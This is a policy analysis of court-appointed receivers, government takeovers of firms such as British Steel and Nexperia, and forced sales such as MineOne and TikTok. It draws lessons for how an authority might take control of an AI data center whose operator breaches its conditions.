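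Deml filed an action plan on 14 July 2026, promising to work with the city where possible and to use the office's full authority where necessary (Nunez Remediation Manager, 2026). It is too early to judge the results, but the Rikers case shows how long a court may wait before appointing a manager. The appointment came more than ten years after the settlement and 14 months after the contempt finding.

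### Jackson's water system

Jackson got a manager much faster because the city agreed to one. Its main treatment plant failed in August 2022, after decades of neglect. The federal government sued, and that November the city accepted an order that put an engineer, Ted Henifin, in charge of the drinking water system as "interim third-party manager". The Mississippi Free Press reported that he inherited broken meters, an unreliable billing system, worn-out plants and pipes, and a shortage of qualified operators. The federal government provided more than half a billion dollars.

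Henifin's utility, JXN Water, collected 86% of the money it billed in the first quarter of 2026, up from 60% in late 2023, according to *Water Collections Rise to 86%* (2026), a local blog's summary of his quarterly report. The number of payments rose less, from 54% to 63% of bills, so larger customers probably account for much of the gain. Some of it also came from disconnecting accounts for nonpayment, 7,961 in 2025 and another 3,106 in the first three months of 2026.

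About $150 million of the federal money was for operating costs, and it ran out by May 2025, before billing had improved enough to replace it. Henifin asked the judge, Henry Wingate, for a 12% rate increase, but Wingate wanted to try every other source of money first because Jackson is poor, as News From The States reported. Henifin warned that the utility was insolvent. By February 2026 the court had approved an increase, but another $54 million in federal funds had not arrived. Henifin told the city to pay more than $1.5 million towards the water system's debt by 1 March to avoid a default, according to the Northside Sun's *Mayor Horhn City Will Protect Residents While Meeting Critical Water Debt Obligations* (2026).

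In its ruling on rates, the U.S. District Court (2026) described itself as acting "in a CEO capacity". The role is awkward for a judge, who has to hear the parties before raising prices, when a chief executive whose company is running out of cash could raise them in an afternoon. A court overseeing a data center would have to make similar decisions about electricity contracts and customers' prices in less time.

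It is also unclear who will run the system after Henifin. He and the previous mayor campaigned together at first, but their relationship collapsed. The state then passed House Bill 1677, a law on Jackson's water. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court (2026) was examining whether that law encroached on the court's authority over the system.

### Bulb

Bulb, which supplied energy to about 1.5 million British customers, failed in November 2021, when wholesale prices rose above the maximum that the regulator allowed suppliers to charge. It was too large for the usual remedy of passing customers to a rival, so the government used the special administration regime for energy suppliers for the first time. Administrators kept the company running with government loans while they looked for a buyer. About a year later, Bulb's customers moved to a competitor, Octopus Energy.

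The government had accepted an open-ended risk because it was paying for energy at market prices. In November 2022 the official forecast of the gross cost was £6.5 billion, but wholesale prices then fell and the estimate dropped to £3.02 billion. The improvement was largely luck, since the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) attributes it mainly to the fall in prices.

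Octopus had to repay the support it received after the sale and hand over some of the profit it made as prices fell. In May 2023 the administrators expected this to raise £2.8 billion, about £0.2 billion less than the gross cost. The government intended to recover any shortfall from energy consumers, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. Octopus eventually paid more than £3 billion, finishing on 30 September 2024. On these figures, the final cost to taxpayers was close to zero, leaving little or nothing for consumers to cover. The government planned to calculate the exact cost when the administration ended.

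NotLtd's *UK Government nets £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* gives a more positive account, but it appears to count only the money that changed hands after the sale. The government had already spent about £1.5 billion running Bulb before then, which cancels out the profit.

Bulb's was the only one of these takeovers to end quickly, but it was also the easiest. Its managers were not defying anyone. It sold the same product as its competitors and had no power stations to look after, so moving its customers mostly meant moving accounts.

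### What separated progress from drift

| Case | From first lawsuit to manager | Time under the manager | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California prison medical care | 5 years | 20 years | Care at three prisons still under the receiver |
| Rikers Island | About 14 years | Under a year | First action plan filed |
| Jackson drinking water | Under a year, by agreement | 4 years | Finances fragile, successor disputed |
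| Bulb | No lawsuit over a breach | About a year until the sale | Customers with Octopus, loans repaid |

These four cases cannot establish what makes a takeover succeed, though they are more useful for showing how takeovers stall. Judges reserve receivership for the worst institutions, and an institution at its lowest point may improve somewhat under anyone. There was also no similar prison system or water utility without a court-appointed manager to compare them with. Three of the four defendants were public bodies, which cannot go out of business or move their assets abroad and have no shareholders to claim compensation.

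The clearest difference between these cases is funding. California's receiver could ask a judge to make the state pay, and Bulb's administrators could draw on the Treasury. Henifin depended on grants that ran out and rates he could not set, so he spent much of his time warning about insolvency. Similarly, the Resolution Trust Corporation had to keep running failed thrifts when Congress stopped funding it.

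Even with authority over staff, a receiver may struggle to find enough qualified people. California's receiver could double a doctor's pay, yet in 2026 nearly half of the prisons had filled less than 75% of their permanent posts for doctors and similar staff. Those prisons made up much of the difference with contractors and remote appointments. An appointed data center manager could also use contractors if the court allowed the contractors access to the systems and the operator's suppliers cooperated.

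Targets work better when there are few of them. In 2021 the monitor at Rikers warned that trying to carry out hundreds of provisions without priorities would "simply immobilize" the jail department. California's prison receivership began with a broad test of will, capacity and leadership, and returned no prison for nine years. It moved faster once the receiver could return one prison at a time. A court could likewise return a data center in stages, starting with the building and the lawful tenants' machines, and keep control of large training runs until the operator passed an inspection.

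Ending a takeover depends mostly on who runs the operation next. Octopus wanted Bulb's customers and had the systems to serve them. In California and New York, the only realistic successor is the department that failed, so the manager has to rebuild it before leaving. A court that took over a data center could sell it to a competent buyer or have a manager reform the existing operator. Selling would probably be quicker, but a solvent owner would fight a sale harder than it would fight a temporary manager.

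## Governments that took control of working factories and refineries

A factory is harder to take over than an energy supplier like Bulb because its machines have to keep working during the takeover. Since 2019, authorities in the Netherlands, Britain and Germany have taken control of a chipmaker, a steelworks, an oil company and a gas trader. Most of the sites kept running with their existing workers. The worst problems were that the new managers could not control plants abroad, suppliers had to be paid, and there was no agreed way to end the takeover.

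### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. Britain had already forced Nexperia to sell a chip plant in Newport, Wales.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the company's chief executive had improperly transferred product assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. The order was meant to keep Nexperia's products available to Europe in an emergency. It let normal production continue and did not replace the management.

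The day after the government's order, Nexperia's other directors petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. Acting separately from the government, the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The law firm CMS dates the first measures to the day of the petition, while another firm, Loyens & Loeff, lists rulings on 7, 8 and 13 October.

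The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's holding company still owns those shares but has temporarily lost its majority of the votes. The court left it in control of one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and see company information. Nexperia (2026) announced that interim chief executive Stefan Tilger would continue to lead the company with its operations and legal chiefs and Guido Dierick, the court's appointee.

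One of the court's grounds was that Nexperia had broken commitments to the Dutch government, which makes this the closest of these cases to that of a data center operator breaking its conditions. But the government says it took no part in the court proceedings. The directors brought the case, and had reason to, because the chief executive had restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal. If a data center's executives all supported the breach, nobody inside the company would go to court.

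China responded with an export control on all of Nexperia's Chinese sites. This hurt the company because its European plants make wafers, the silicon discs that hold many chips, while its Chinese arm packages and distributes the chips. Relations between the two sides broke down in October and shortages followed, according to Business Reporter's *Dutch court orders Nexperia investigation*. AP reported that the dispute shook carmakers worldwide. The Amsterdam court had legal control of the parent company, but it could not make the Chinese plants follow instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen.

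China agreed to allow exports of the chips again as part of a trade deal with the United States. On 19 November 2025, 50 days after issuing his order, Karremans suspended it as a constructive step. This did not return Nexperia to Wingtech, because the court's measures did not depend on the minister's order. The Dutch government could therefore make a concession to China while the court kept the managers it had appointed in place.

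It is hard to tell how much of the disruption came from the takeover itself. China's export control stopped deliveries directly, and Nexperia also faced a new American rule that extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. But the split continued after the governments withdrew or suspended their measures during 2025. In February 2026 the court found that a rift had developed after it intervened, severely disrupting production and putting deliveries to customers at serious risk. Vimal (2026), in *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe, keeps interim controls in place*, noted no sign of a new chip shortage at that point. The court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run and kept its measures in force.

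The two sides have since fought mainly through the courts. By September 2026, a court in Dongguan, China, had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* that Nexperia said the freeze would not affect daily operations.

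In November Nexperia began a $2 billion lawsuit against Wingtech, Zhang and two Nexperia companies in China. Nexperia alleges that they built a separate supply chain that competes with it, which Wingtech denies, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). The lawsuit suggests that Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen does not control the two companies in practice, since it could otherwise have ordered them to stop.

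On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China. It also warned that anyone who helped violate the Chinese court's freeze might be liable under Chinese law, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Nexperia's staff in China could therefore breach a Chinese order by obeying the Dutch court.

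### British Steel

The British government has used two methods to keep British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe, in northern England, running. The plant has the country's last two working blast furnaces, which make iron from ore. They are designed to run continuously, and restarting one after it cools is costly and complicated.

British Steel failed in 2019, when its owner, the private equity firm Greybull Capital, could not get another £30 million from the government. The Official Receiver, the public official who handles compulsory liquidations, took over and appointed the accounting firm EY to manage the business. In March 2020 the Chinese steelmaker Jingye bought it.

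By 2025 Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day. In March it rejected a £500 million government grant towards cleaner furnaces and announced plans to close the existing ones. Officials then learned that British Steel was cancelling orders for raw materials and that some shipments were being diverted. They offered to buy the materials themselves, but Jingye did not agree terms.

On Saturday 12 April 2025 Parliament returned from its Easter break and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a day. The act lets a minister instruct a steel company in order to stop it from shutting down. Jingye, British Steel's owner, kept its shares, but the government barred its representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. Officials and EY staff arrived that evening, and British Steel announced an interim chief executive two days later. On 25 April the plant was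 one day away from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, and a ship brought more on 30 April.

| | 2019–20 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Compulsory liquidation | Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 |
| Owner during control | The insolvent company | Jingye |
| Who ran the plant | The Official Receiver, with EY | Company managers, under a minister's instructions |
| Public spending | £604 million paid to the Official Receiver | £377 million by 31 January 2026 |
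| Average per day | At least £1.4 million | £1.3 million |
| How it ended | Sale to Jingye | Nationalisation |

The spending totals come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). The daily figure for 2019–20 is a rough minimum, calculated as if the liquidation began on 1 January 2019, and some of the money may have gone on winding up the old company. Jingye paid only £30 million in 2020, according to its accounts, so finding a buyer did not mean the government recovered its costs.

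The second intervention left the owner, Jingye, in place, which complicated the funding. The Treasury approved each payment separately, and officials then needed about three working days to make it. They also had to notify Jingye in writing and instruct British Steel to accept the money. The payments count as loans, but they have no interest rate or repayment schedule, and the National Audit Office saw no sign that British Steel could repay them.

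British Steel had received £359 million by the end of January 2026. It spent £209 million of that on raw materials, £57 million on staff and £32 million on energy. By 14 May the government had provided about £484 million, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2026). The Department for Business and Trade had no budget for this spending and had to look for savings elsewhere.

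Most encouragingly, British Steel's permanent workforce grew from 3,683 to 4,052 in the first nine months, and some people who had left came back. The government ran the site with a team of only ten, supported by advisers from EY, who did not make management decisions. The number of EY advisers fell from 26 to about 15. At the start, the company had 203 critical jobs to fill, including chief operating officer and head of human resources, so the managers Jingye left behind were not enough.

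Steel production fell short of the weekly plan almost every week until the end of January, largely because old equipment kept breaking down. In December 2025, both furnaces had long, unrelated outages. The government had approved only about £1 million of investment because it did not want to spend on equipment that a later restructuring might scrap, so its uncertainty about the plant's future made the plant harder to run. Customers were also cautious. Network Rail, which maintains Britain's railways, signed a £500 million contract with British Steel in June 2025 for 80% of its rails, down from the roughly 95% it bought from Scunthorpe around 2019.

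The intervention prevented a sudden closure, which a government unit had estimated could eliminate up to 10,000 jobs in a reasonable worst case. But the National Audit Office concluded that the government had acted "without a clear exit strategy". Only two weeks before the act passed, officials had advised against intervening, and they had neither the money nor the legal power ready.

The UK government could not agree a sale with Jingye, according to its *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership*. A second act became law on 15 July 2026, and British Steel passed into public ownership the next day, according to Railway Pro's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry* (2026). Westminster Brief's *British Steel* reports that a minister told Parliament the government had made the transfer outside working hours so that operations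 could continue. An independent evaluation will decide whether Jingye receives compensation, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Two German trusteeships

Germany took control of subsidiaries of the Russian energy companies Gazprom and Rosneft in 2022. It expropriated Gazprom, but Rosneft still owns its German business after more than four years of trusteeship.

Gazprom Germania traded and stored gas. In April 2022 Germany's economics ministry made the federal network regulator its trustee, after Gazprom breached German foreign trade law by trying to transfer the company to new Russian owners without approval. Russia then imposed sanctions on the company and cut off gas to some of its subsidiaries, which had to buy replacements at very high prices. The state development bank KfW lent the company billions of euros. The company took the name SEFE, and the government nationalised it in November 2022.

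The government now wants to privatise SEFE, according to n-tv's *Privatisierung ehemaliger Gazprom-Tochter könnte Milliarden bringen* (2026). The parliamentary group of Die Linke, a left-wing opposition party, opposes the sale. It argues in *Stoppt den Ausverkauf von Uniper und SEFE* that the government's agreement with the European Commission does not require it to sell the gas storage sites and networks. If it does sell, the government can offer a buyer full ownership.

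It cannot do that with Rosneft's two German subsidiaries, because Rosneft still owns them. Their trusteeship began under the Energy Security Act, which allows trusteeships of up to six months at a time. The ministry renewed it repeatedly, then made it open-ended. Rosneft sued over the change to an open-ended term, but by October 2026 the case was on hold, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

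The subsidiaries' most important asset is their stake in the Schwedt refinery, the fourth largest in Germany. By its own account, the refinery supplies 90% of the motor fuel in Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg. It had secured enough work for the summer of 2026, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PCK-Raffinerie Schwedt* (2026), but only with help. In July the economics ministry said new deliveries would replace missing crude oil, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund sieht Versorgungssicherheit für PCK-Raffinerie gestärkt* (2026). The trustee could use its votes to influence the refinery, but not to guarantee its supply of crude oil.

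The unsettled ownership also discourages investment. Märkische Oderzeitung's *PCK in Schwedt* (2026) reports that many companies are interested in the industrial park around the refinery, but the trusteeship holds them back. Michael Kellner, a Green member of parliament, tried and failed to have the refinery nationalised under the previous government. In an interview published as Märkische Oderzeitung's *PCK Erdölraffinerie Schwedt*, he said that, in hindsight, Germany should have expropriated Rosneft at once.

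The contrast with SEFE supports his point about speed, but SEFE was easier to expropriate in one respect, because it needed so much public money that the state could turn its support into ownership. A government would find this harder with a profitable data center operator, which would not need rescuing.

### Staff, foreign plants, money and exit

| Case | Did staff stay? | Did foreign parts of the firm cooperate? | Who supplied working capital? | How did control end? |
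|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexperia | Largely in Europe, under an interim chief executive | No, the Chinese arm broke away | The company; neither the order nor the court provided public money | The minister suspended his order; the court's control continues |
| British Steel, 2019–20 | Enough to keep the plant running | Not needed for production | The government | Sale to Jingye |
| British Steel, 2025–26 | Yes, and numbers rose | Not needed for production, but the owner would not fund it | The government | Nationalisation |
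| Rosneft Deutschland | Enough to keep the business running | The Russian owner sued | Mainly the business itself | It has not ended |
| Gazprom Germania (SEFE) | Enough to keep the business running | No, Russia cut off gas | The government | Nationalisation; sale planned |

None of these takeovers failed because the workers walked out. Steelworkers at Scunthorpe had good reason to stay, since the plant would otherwise have closed and Britain has few other steelworks. Nexperia's European managers wanted the chief executive removed. Engineers who run AI clusters have much better prospects elsewhere and might not share the authority's view of the breach, so these cases probably understate how hard it would be to staff a data center after a takeover.

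Foreign operations mattered most where the plant could not work without them. British Steel could replace its owner's purchasing department by buying ore from other suppliers, but Nexperia could not quickly replace its Chinese packaging plants. Before taking over a company, an authority would need to know which parts of its production the court cannot control and how long the rest could run without them.

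Public money kept British Steel and SEFE running, which made those takeovers expensive. Nexperia and Rosneft's subsidiaries had paying customers. A profitable data center would too, unless its largest tenant was the one that had broken the rules.

All three takeovers that have ended left the plant with a new owner. The sample is small, and Russia's war made it almost impossible to return SEFE to Gazprom. But these cases suggest that a government taking control from an unwilling owner should prepare for a sale or a purchase from the start, even if it calls the measure temporary.

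### How a data center compares with a furnace or a chip plant

A blast furnace and an AI data center both run day and night, need skilled operators and depend on a constant supply of energy. However, a data center can stop safely and restart later if its staff save the work in progress and shut the machines down in the right order, whereas a furnace that cools may be very expensive to bring back. The government had days to save Scunthorpe. An authority could switch off most of the 100-megawatt example site for a day or two while it worked out who held which passwords, which would disrupt customers but not ruin the plant.

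A data center's main input is electricity, which it uses as it arrives, with only limited backup from batteries and diesel generators. An operator could not run down a stockpile of ore, as British Steel did, but it could stop paying the electricity bill. The British government considered giving guarantees to British Steel's gas and electricity suppliers so that the company could keep its preferential rates. A manager taking over a data center might need a similar guarantee ready beforehand, especially if the supplier's contract was with the departing operator.

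A data center is more like Nexperia in its dependence on other sites. The example site's AI chips need a control plane to assign them work, just as Nexperia's wafers need a packaging plant, and both may be in another country and run by the old owner. A hostile operator could act faster than Nexperia's Chinese arm did, because it could withdraw software access in minutes and copy model weights over a network. But replacing the software might be quicker than building a packaging plant, if the new manager physically controlled the machines and had engineers who knew them.

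Locking the old owner out of a data center would also take different preparation, because someone would have to revoke the old operator's remote access before the new manager walked in. At Scunthorpe, barring Jingye's representatives from the gates and the company accounts was enough to secure control on the first evening. The government paid the consulting firm Accenture to review British Steel's cybersecurity only weeks later, in May and June.

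## Forced sale to an approved owner

British Steel and Gazprom Germania both got new owners, but only after governments had spent heavily to keep them running. A forced sale is meant to change the owner without the government first running the business or paying the owner. The United States has two well-developed versions, one for mergers that would reduce competition and one for foreign owners who might endanger national security.

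### How the procedure works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American merger law alongside the Department of Justice, often lets two companies merge if they agree to sell a business in which they compete. If the FTC doubts that a suitable buyer exists, it can require the companies to sign a contract with a buyer before it accepts the settlement. Otherwise the companies usually get a few months to find a buyer, whom the FTC must approve.

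Until the sale closes, the FTC may require the companies to run the business separately, with its own managers. An independent monitor, paid by the companies, checks that they do. After the sale, the seller often provides transitional services, such as payroll or computer systems, until the buyer can replace them. If the companies miss the deadline, the FTC can appoint a trustee to sell the business with no minimum price. Some orders also let the trustee offer a larger or more attractive set of assets, which gives the companies a strong reason to sell on time.

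At the 100-megawatt example site, the most important transitional service would be the cloud company's control plane, which a buyer might need for months. If the cloud company was the one that broke the rules, it would keep assigning work to the chips after it had officially left.

Foreign owners face a harsher version of forced sale. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies and some land. The president can block a purchase that threatens national security or, if it has already gone through, order the buyer to sell. President Biden gave such an order to sell in May 2024 to MineOne, a company with Chinese owners that mined cryptocurrency at a data center in Wyoming. *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024), published in the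 Federal Register, contains the terms.

| | Typical FTC merger order | MineOne order |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A few months, or a buyer under contract beforehand | 120 days, unless CFIUS extended it |
| Running the business until the sale | Separate managers | No provision; the owner had to stay away |
| Checking compliance | Independent monitor | Weekly certificates from the owner, and government inspections |
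| Approving the buyer | The FTC must approve | CFIUS had 10 business days to object |
| If the owner does not sell | A trustee sells, at no minimum price | The Attorney General enforces the order |
| Help from the seller afterwards | Transitional services | None |

The order banned MineOne from "physical or logical access", which included logging in remotely, except where CFIUS decided that the sale or the removal of equipment required it. An order against an AI data center would need similar wording. MineOne also had to tell CFIUS within 24 hours if it learned of a possible loan default that could obstruct the order, presumably because a lender might otherwise seize the property first.

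CFIUS could consider a buyer's nationality and any contractual, financial, family or employment ties it had to MineOne. This test helps stop an owner from selling to a friend. But applied strictly at the example site, it would rule out the AI developer, the cloud company and the lenders, who know the site best.

### The owner's right to reply

Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies in 2012 that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a US Navy site. It did not ask CFIUS for approval first. CFIUS restricted its access to the sites and stopped construction, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the president had deprived Ralls of its property without due process of law, the constitutional right to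 a fair procedure.

According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the court required the government to tell an owner what it intends to do, show the owner the unclassified evidence and allow a reply. Ralls had presented its case to CFIUS without knowing which concerns it had to answer. The court did not review the president's judgement that Ralls's wind farms were a threat, because the statute bars courts from doing so, and the ruling therefore gave Ralls no right to keep them.

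Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) doubted that the Ralls ruling would affect most foreign purchases, because the parties usually notify CFIUS before closing, when the buyer's property rights are still conditional. An operator that has owned its data center for years is in the same position as Ralls and would have a strong claim to notice and a chance to reply. But it would receive that notice while it still controlled the machines and could copy the model weights or delete records.

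An authority could try to freeze the site first and hear the owner afterwards, much as CFIUS did with its early restrictions on Ralls. But according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), the appeals court sent Ralls's challenge to those restrictions back to the lower court without ruling on it, so the case does not settle how much an authority may do before the hearing.

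Under the MineOne order, if a court found part of the order invalid because officials had skipped a required step, the officials would have to go back and take that step. An owner that won on procedural grounds would therefore probably only delay the sale.

### How often divestitures succeed

The FTC (2017) evaluated 89 of its merger orders from 2006 to 2012. It studied 50 by interviewing buyers, sellers, competitors and customers and by analysing sales data. It sent questionnaires to the buyers in another 15, which covered familiar industries such as supermarkets and pharmacies. It assessed the remaining 24, all in pharmaceuticals, from its own records and public information.

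In the 50 case studies, the FTC called a remedy a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two to three years, and a qualified success if competition recovered more slowly. More than 80% of the 50 orders maintained or restored competition.

The results depended on what the companies had sold. Every sale of an ongoing business succeeded, compared with about 70% of sales of selected assets, such as a factory or a product line without the rest of the company. Some buyers complained that they had too little time to examine what they were buying, that the sale left out things they needed, or that back-office functions were hard to transfer.

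These findings favour selling a data center as a going concern. At the example site, however, the special-purpose vehicle and the cloud company each own only part of the business, so a sale by either alone would transfer only selected assets. To offer a buyer the whole business, the authority would need power over both companies, or a contract obliging the cloud company to keep working for the new owner.

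The success rates would probably be lower for a defiant operator. Merging companies agree to sell because they want the FTC to approve a larger deal, while the operator would gain nothing by cooperating. The FTC was also evaluating its own work, and it measured competition, which is weak evidence of whether a plant kept running or obeyed safety rules. The ongoing businesses may also have been easier cases.

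Later supermarket mergers show the risk of approving the wrong buyer. In 2015 Haggen, a chain of 18 supermarkets, bought 146 more that Albertsons and Safeway had to sell under an FTC order. It filed for bankruptcy that September, and Albertsons bought some of the stores back. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked Kroger's purchase of Albertsons, partly because she doubted that the proposed buyer of 579 stores, which was mainly a wholesaler, could use them to compete successfully. A company that has run only one small computing cluster might similarly struggle with a 100-megawatt site.

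### When the best buyers cannot bid

Specialised assets are worth most to companies in the same industry. Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, argued that when financial distress forces a company to sell such assets, its competitors are probably short of money for the same reasons. The assets then sell for less than they would be worth in their best use, which economists call a fire sale.

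Evidence from defaulted companies supports the theory. According to *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms?*, creditors recover less when the industry is in distress and its surviving companies are short of cash, particularly if other industries cannot easily use the assets. Failed banks were also sold to less suitable buyers when nearby banks lacked capital.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the example site is worth $5 billion as a going concern to one cloud company, $4.6 billion to a second, and $3 billion to an investment fund that would have to hire an operator. In an open auction, bidding would stop at about $4.6 billion, when the second company drops out.

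| Who can bid | Who wins | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Both cloud companies and the fund | First cloud company | $4.6 billion |
| First cloud company and the fund | First cloud company | $3 billion |
| The fund alone | The fund | $3 billion at most |

If the second cloud company cannot bid, the owner receives $1.6 billion less, but the site still goes to the company that can use it best. If neither cloud company can bid, the site also goes to a less capable buyer.

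The second cloud company might drop out because it is short of money, but the authority could also exclude it. A competition regulator might object to its size, or a safety regulator to its record. Strict approval rules can therefore cause a fire sale even when the industry is prosperous. This is a problem for AI data centers because few companies can run one, most of those companies are large, and some of them train the kind of model that the authority may be worried about.

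However, a forced sale for a safety breach need not coincide with a slump. During a boom, rivals that need more computing capacity may bid eagerly. A low price is more likely if one new rule puts many operators in breach at once, because all of them would be selling and unable to buy. An authority could improve the price by approving several operators in advance, as bank regulators do, or by allowing more time for the sale, provided somebody else controls the site in the meantime.

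### A computing site near a missile base

In June 2022, MineOne bought a 12-acre site in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within a mile of Warren Air Force Base, which houses nuclear missiles. CFIUS learned of the purchase from a member of the public. It concluded that the location and the partly foreign cryptocurrency mining equipment could help someone spy on the base, and that no agreement with MineOne would remove the risk. On 13 May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to divest the site. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024), this was only the eighth such presidential prohibition, and the first to use CFIUS's newer powers over land.

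MineOne had finished building the data center only the year before. It had 90 days to remove its equipment and everything it had built, and the deadline for the sale was a month after that. The government was therefore forcing the sale of the land without the data center.

The week before the order, MineOne had agreed to sell the site and an undeveloped plot nearby to CleanSpark, a bitcoin-mining company from Las Vegas, for $18.75 million in cash. CoStar News' *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs After US Bans China-Controlled Firm* reported that the price did not include the equipment or existing infrastructure, and that CleanSpark intended to build its own data centers. But the local development organisation that had sold MineOne the land had a right of first refusal, which let it buy the site back before anyone else, and its chief executive planned to recommend that it do so. CleanSpark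 tried to negotiate a settlement, and the two companies later revised their contract to account for the need for CFIUS's approval.

MineOne is technologically the closest of these cases to an AI data center, but it is a poor model for keeping one running. A Bitcoin mine has few outside customers to protect, and the government distrusted the machines as well as the owner. If an authority objects only to the operator of an AI data center, it has no reason to order the site's demolition. Before ordering a sale, it should check whether a landlord, tenant or lender has a right of first refusal.

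### The Newport chip plant

Newport Wafer Fab, the Welsh plant that Britain forced Nexperia to sell, kept working. Nexperia raised its stake in the plant from 14% to 100% on 5 July 2021. On 16 November 2022, the government used the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to order it to sell at least 86% (*Publication of notice of Final Order*, UK government, 2022). Schmidt, Lee and Pizzetti (2022) noted in *Takeaways For Transaction Parties After UK Acquisition Block* that Britain had not previously used the act's retrospective powers to undo a completed corporate acquisition.

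Finding a buyer took nearly a year. Nexperia (2023) announced on 8 November 2023 that Vishay, an American maker of electronic components, would pay $177 million in cash for the plant. Nexperia said it would continue to challenge the government's order. The purchase closed in March 2024, almost 16 months after the order, and Semiconductor Today reported that Vishay had acquired both the company that owned the plant and its operating subsidiary. Vishay therefore bought an ongoing business, and sales of that kind did best in the FTC's study.

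The plant suffered during the wait. In September 2023 Nexperia proposed cutting about 100 of the plant's roughly 500 jobs, according to Silicon UK's *UK Approves Newport Wafer Fab Sale To US Vishay Intertechnology*. Yole Group's *Vishay Intertechnology to acquire Nexperia’s Newport wafer fab for $177 million* reports that Nexperia's manager for Britain said the order had cut short large investments and the plant needed clarity to avoid further losses. He had an interest in blaming the government, and weak demand for chips may also have played a part. But an owner that has to sell has little reason to invest. The British government similarly hesitated to buy equipment for a steelworks whose future it had not settled.

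The government also reviewed the new owner. The UK government's *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc* (2024) describes a second order that set conditions on Vishay's purchase. An authority selling a data center could likewise require the buyer to accept, before paying, the safety conditions that the old operator broke.

### TikTok's American business

TikTok, a video app with more than 200 million American users, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. President Trump first ordered ByteDance to sell the American business in 2020, but no sale followed. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance gave up control by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, but Trump, back in office, repeatedly postponed enforcement. The last postponement ran to 23 January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US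 Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*.

The deal closed the day before and valued the American business at about $14 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done deal* (2026). Fortune's *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025) reported that the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each took 15% of the new joint venture. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors took 30.1%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The law treats an app as foreign-controlled if owners from a hostile country hold 20% or more.

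ByteDance kept part of TikTok's American business as well as its shares. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the joint venture took charge of data protection, content moderation and the security of the algorithm that selects videos. TikTok's global business kept e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States. At a data center, a similar deal would give the new owner control of security and access while the old operator went on selling computing time. That would be less disruptive than a complete sale, but the old operator would still influence which customers used the chips.

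Within days, on 25 January, a winter storm cut power to an Oracle data center and caused what the joint venture called "a cascading systems failure", according to Caixin Global's *TikTok Outage Puts New US Operations to the Test* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *TikTok US Blames Power Outage for Glitches After Landmark Deal* (2026) reported that millions of Americans could not post videos or load their feeds. Reports of problems had started to fall by the evening of the 26th, but the venture was still working on repairs.

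The transfer probably did not cause the outage, despite the timing. Oracle had hosted TikTok's American data for years before becoming a part-owner, and the storm would have cut the power whoever owned the app. The new structure may have slowed the repairs, but there is no clear evidence that it did.

The outage also caused a political dispute. Arab News' *Oracle says data center outage causing issues faced by US TikTok users* (2026) reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the problems to suppression of content critical of Trump, and that Oracle responded by blaming the weather. When a government has helped choose the owner, people may suspect the government of causing ordinary faults. An AI data center that served the public could attract the same suspicion.

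TikTok's sale also shows how much bargaining power an owner gains when the authority is reluctant to close the business. The penalty for missing the deadline was a ban, which the government was unwilling to impose on so many users. ByteDance got another year and kept a stake just under the legal limit. The Chinese government also had bargaining power, because the White House had to negotiate the outline of the deal with it.

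### Choosing between a sale and a manager

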